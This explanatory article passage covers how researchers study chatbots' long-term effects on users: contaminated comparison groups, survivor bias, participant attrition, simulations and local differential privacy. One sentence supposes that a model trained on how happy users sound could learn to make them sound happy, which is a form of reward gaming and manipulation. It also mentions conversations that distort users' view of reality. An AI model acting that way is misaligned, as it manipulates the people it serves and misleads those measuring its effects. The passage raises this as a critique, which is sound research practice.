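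Researchers are finding it harder to form comparison groups that don't use AI. Before Fang and colleagues gave their participants a chatbot, 47 per cent already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week. If half of a comparison group talks to other chatbots about the same problems, and this affects them as much as the study's chatbot affects its users, the experiment will measure only half of the true effect. Researchers can ask people to stop using chatbots for a month, but those who agree may be those who depend on them least.

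### People who stop using it

A company's conversations come only from people who still use its chatbot, which can make a chatbot that doesn't help, or even does harm, look beneficial. Suppose 80 of 100 users have a loneliness score of 2 and the other 20 have a score of 4, for an average of 2.4. If 15 of the loneliest users stop using the chatbot, the average among those who remain falls to about 2.1, although nobody has become less lonely.

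*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later, whether or not they still used it. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so Character.AI's later records would contain nothing about them. In the study, sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The result was similar whether or not the analysis included those who had stopped.

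This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who were already withdrawing from their friends might have turned to AI companions for that reason. The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants. The researchers used a standard correction, which estimates who was likely to answer the second survey and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction works only if those estimates are right, and they would be wrong if people who were doing badly ignored the second survey for reasons the researchers hadn't measured.

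Paid experiments keep more of their participants. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of theirs for the full four weeks, partly because payment gave people a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have. A year-long trial that lost participants at the rate of the Character.AI study would have to recruit about 4,900 people to finish with as many as Kirk and colleagues did.

### Following people over time

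No single method shows both how people behave naturally and what effects the chatbot has on them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. Randomised trials can identify causes, but they usually last weeks, people drop out, and those who know researchers are recording them may behave differently. Field studies use real conversations and can cover years, but they can't separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life, and companies own most of the data. In simulations, a language model plays the user, so researchers can study dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. However, the simulated user becomes less realistic as the months pass, and may never do anything that isn't in the model's training data.

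Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to combine these methods and to account for timing. In their example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, while a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be getting ill. A tool that samples single conversations would pick up only one mention in the second case and would probably rate it as mild.

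They also suggest that software could estimate people's psychological state from what they type, which would reduce the need for questionnaires. They warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers validate them, since a person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. Another proposal is to use long-term measures as rewards in training, so that developers stop optimising for immediate approval. That could repeat OpenAI's mistake in a new form, because a model rewarded for how happy people sound in their messages might learn to make them sound happy. Surveys that play no part in the training would be a better check.

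### The cost in privacy

Someone has to link ten weeks of a man's conversations to notice that his low mood returns every week, and the linked record resembles a medical file. He may also have written about his wife's drinking or a colleague's affair, and neither the wife nor the colleague agreed to take part in a study.

One safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues recommend is local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before the data leave their device. In a simple version, a phone answers the question "Was this user lonely this week?" by tossing a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" by chance. Nobody can be sure whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still recover the total:

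share who are lonely = 2 × (share who report "yes" − 0.25)

If 45 per cent of phones send "yes", about 40 per cent of the users are lonely. With 10,000 users, the margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with one if every phone sent the true answer. This loss of precision is modest when measuring something common.

The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem for rare harms. Suppose one user in 1,300 had a conversation that severely distorted his view of reality. Even with a million users, the margin of error would be 0.17 percentage points, more than twice the rate the researchers wanted to measure. The method also protects people less when researchers follow them over time than in a single survey. A lonely person's phone reports "yes" three times in four, and anyone else's does so one time in four. After ten weeks of fresh coin tosses, a phone with eight "yes" reports almost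 certainly belongs to someone lonely.

Volunteers who understand what they are giving up are a more practical source of data. They could donate their conversations, answer a short monthly survey and agree to have some feature of their chatbot, such as memory of past conversations, turned on or off at random. Software on their devices could reduce each week's conversations to a few ratings, so that the text never left the device. Researchers would still have to pay people who stopped using the chatbot to keep answering the survey. Volunteers may differ from other users, but random assignment would at least allow a fair comparison between groups of volunteers.

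Such a panel could detect small effects on many people, but it would be poor at finding severe harm. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, if 2,000 people had 20 conversations each, only about 30 of those conversations would severely distort someone's view of reality. A company's full records contain far more of these cases. Researchers also can't ethically assign a person in crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse. To study such people, the company would have to find the dangerous conversations in its records and, with consent and with support available, ask the people who had them what happened next.
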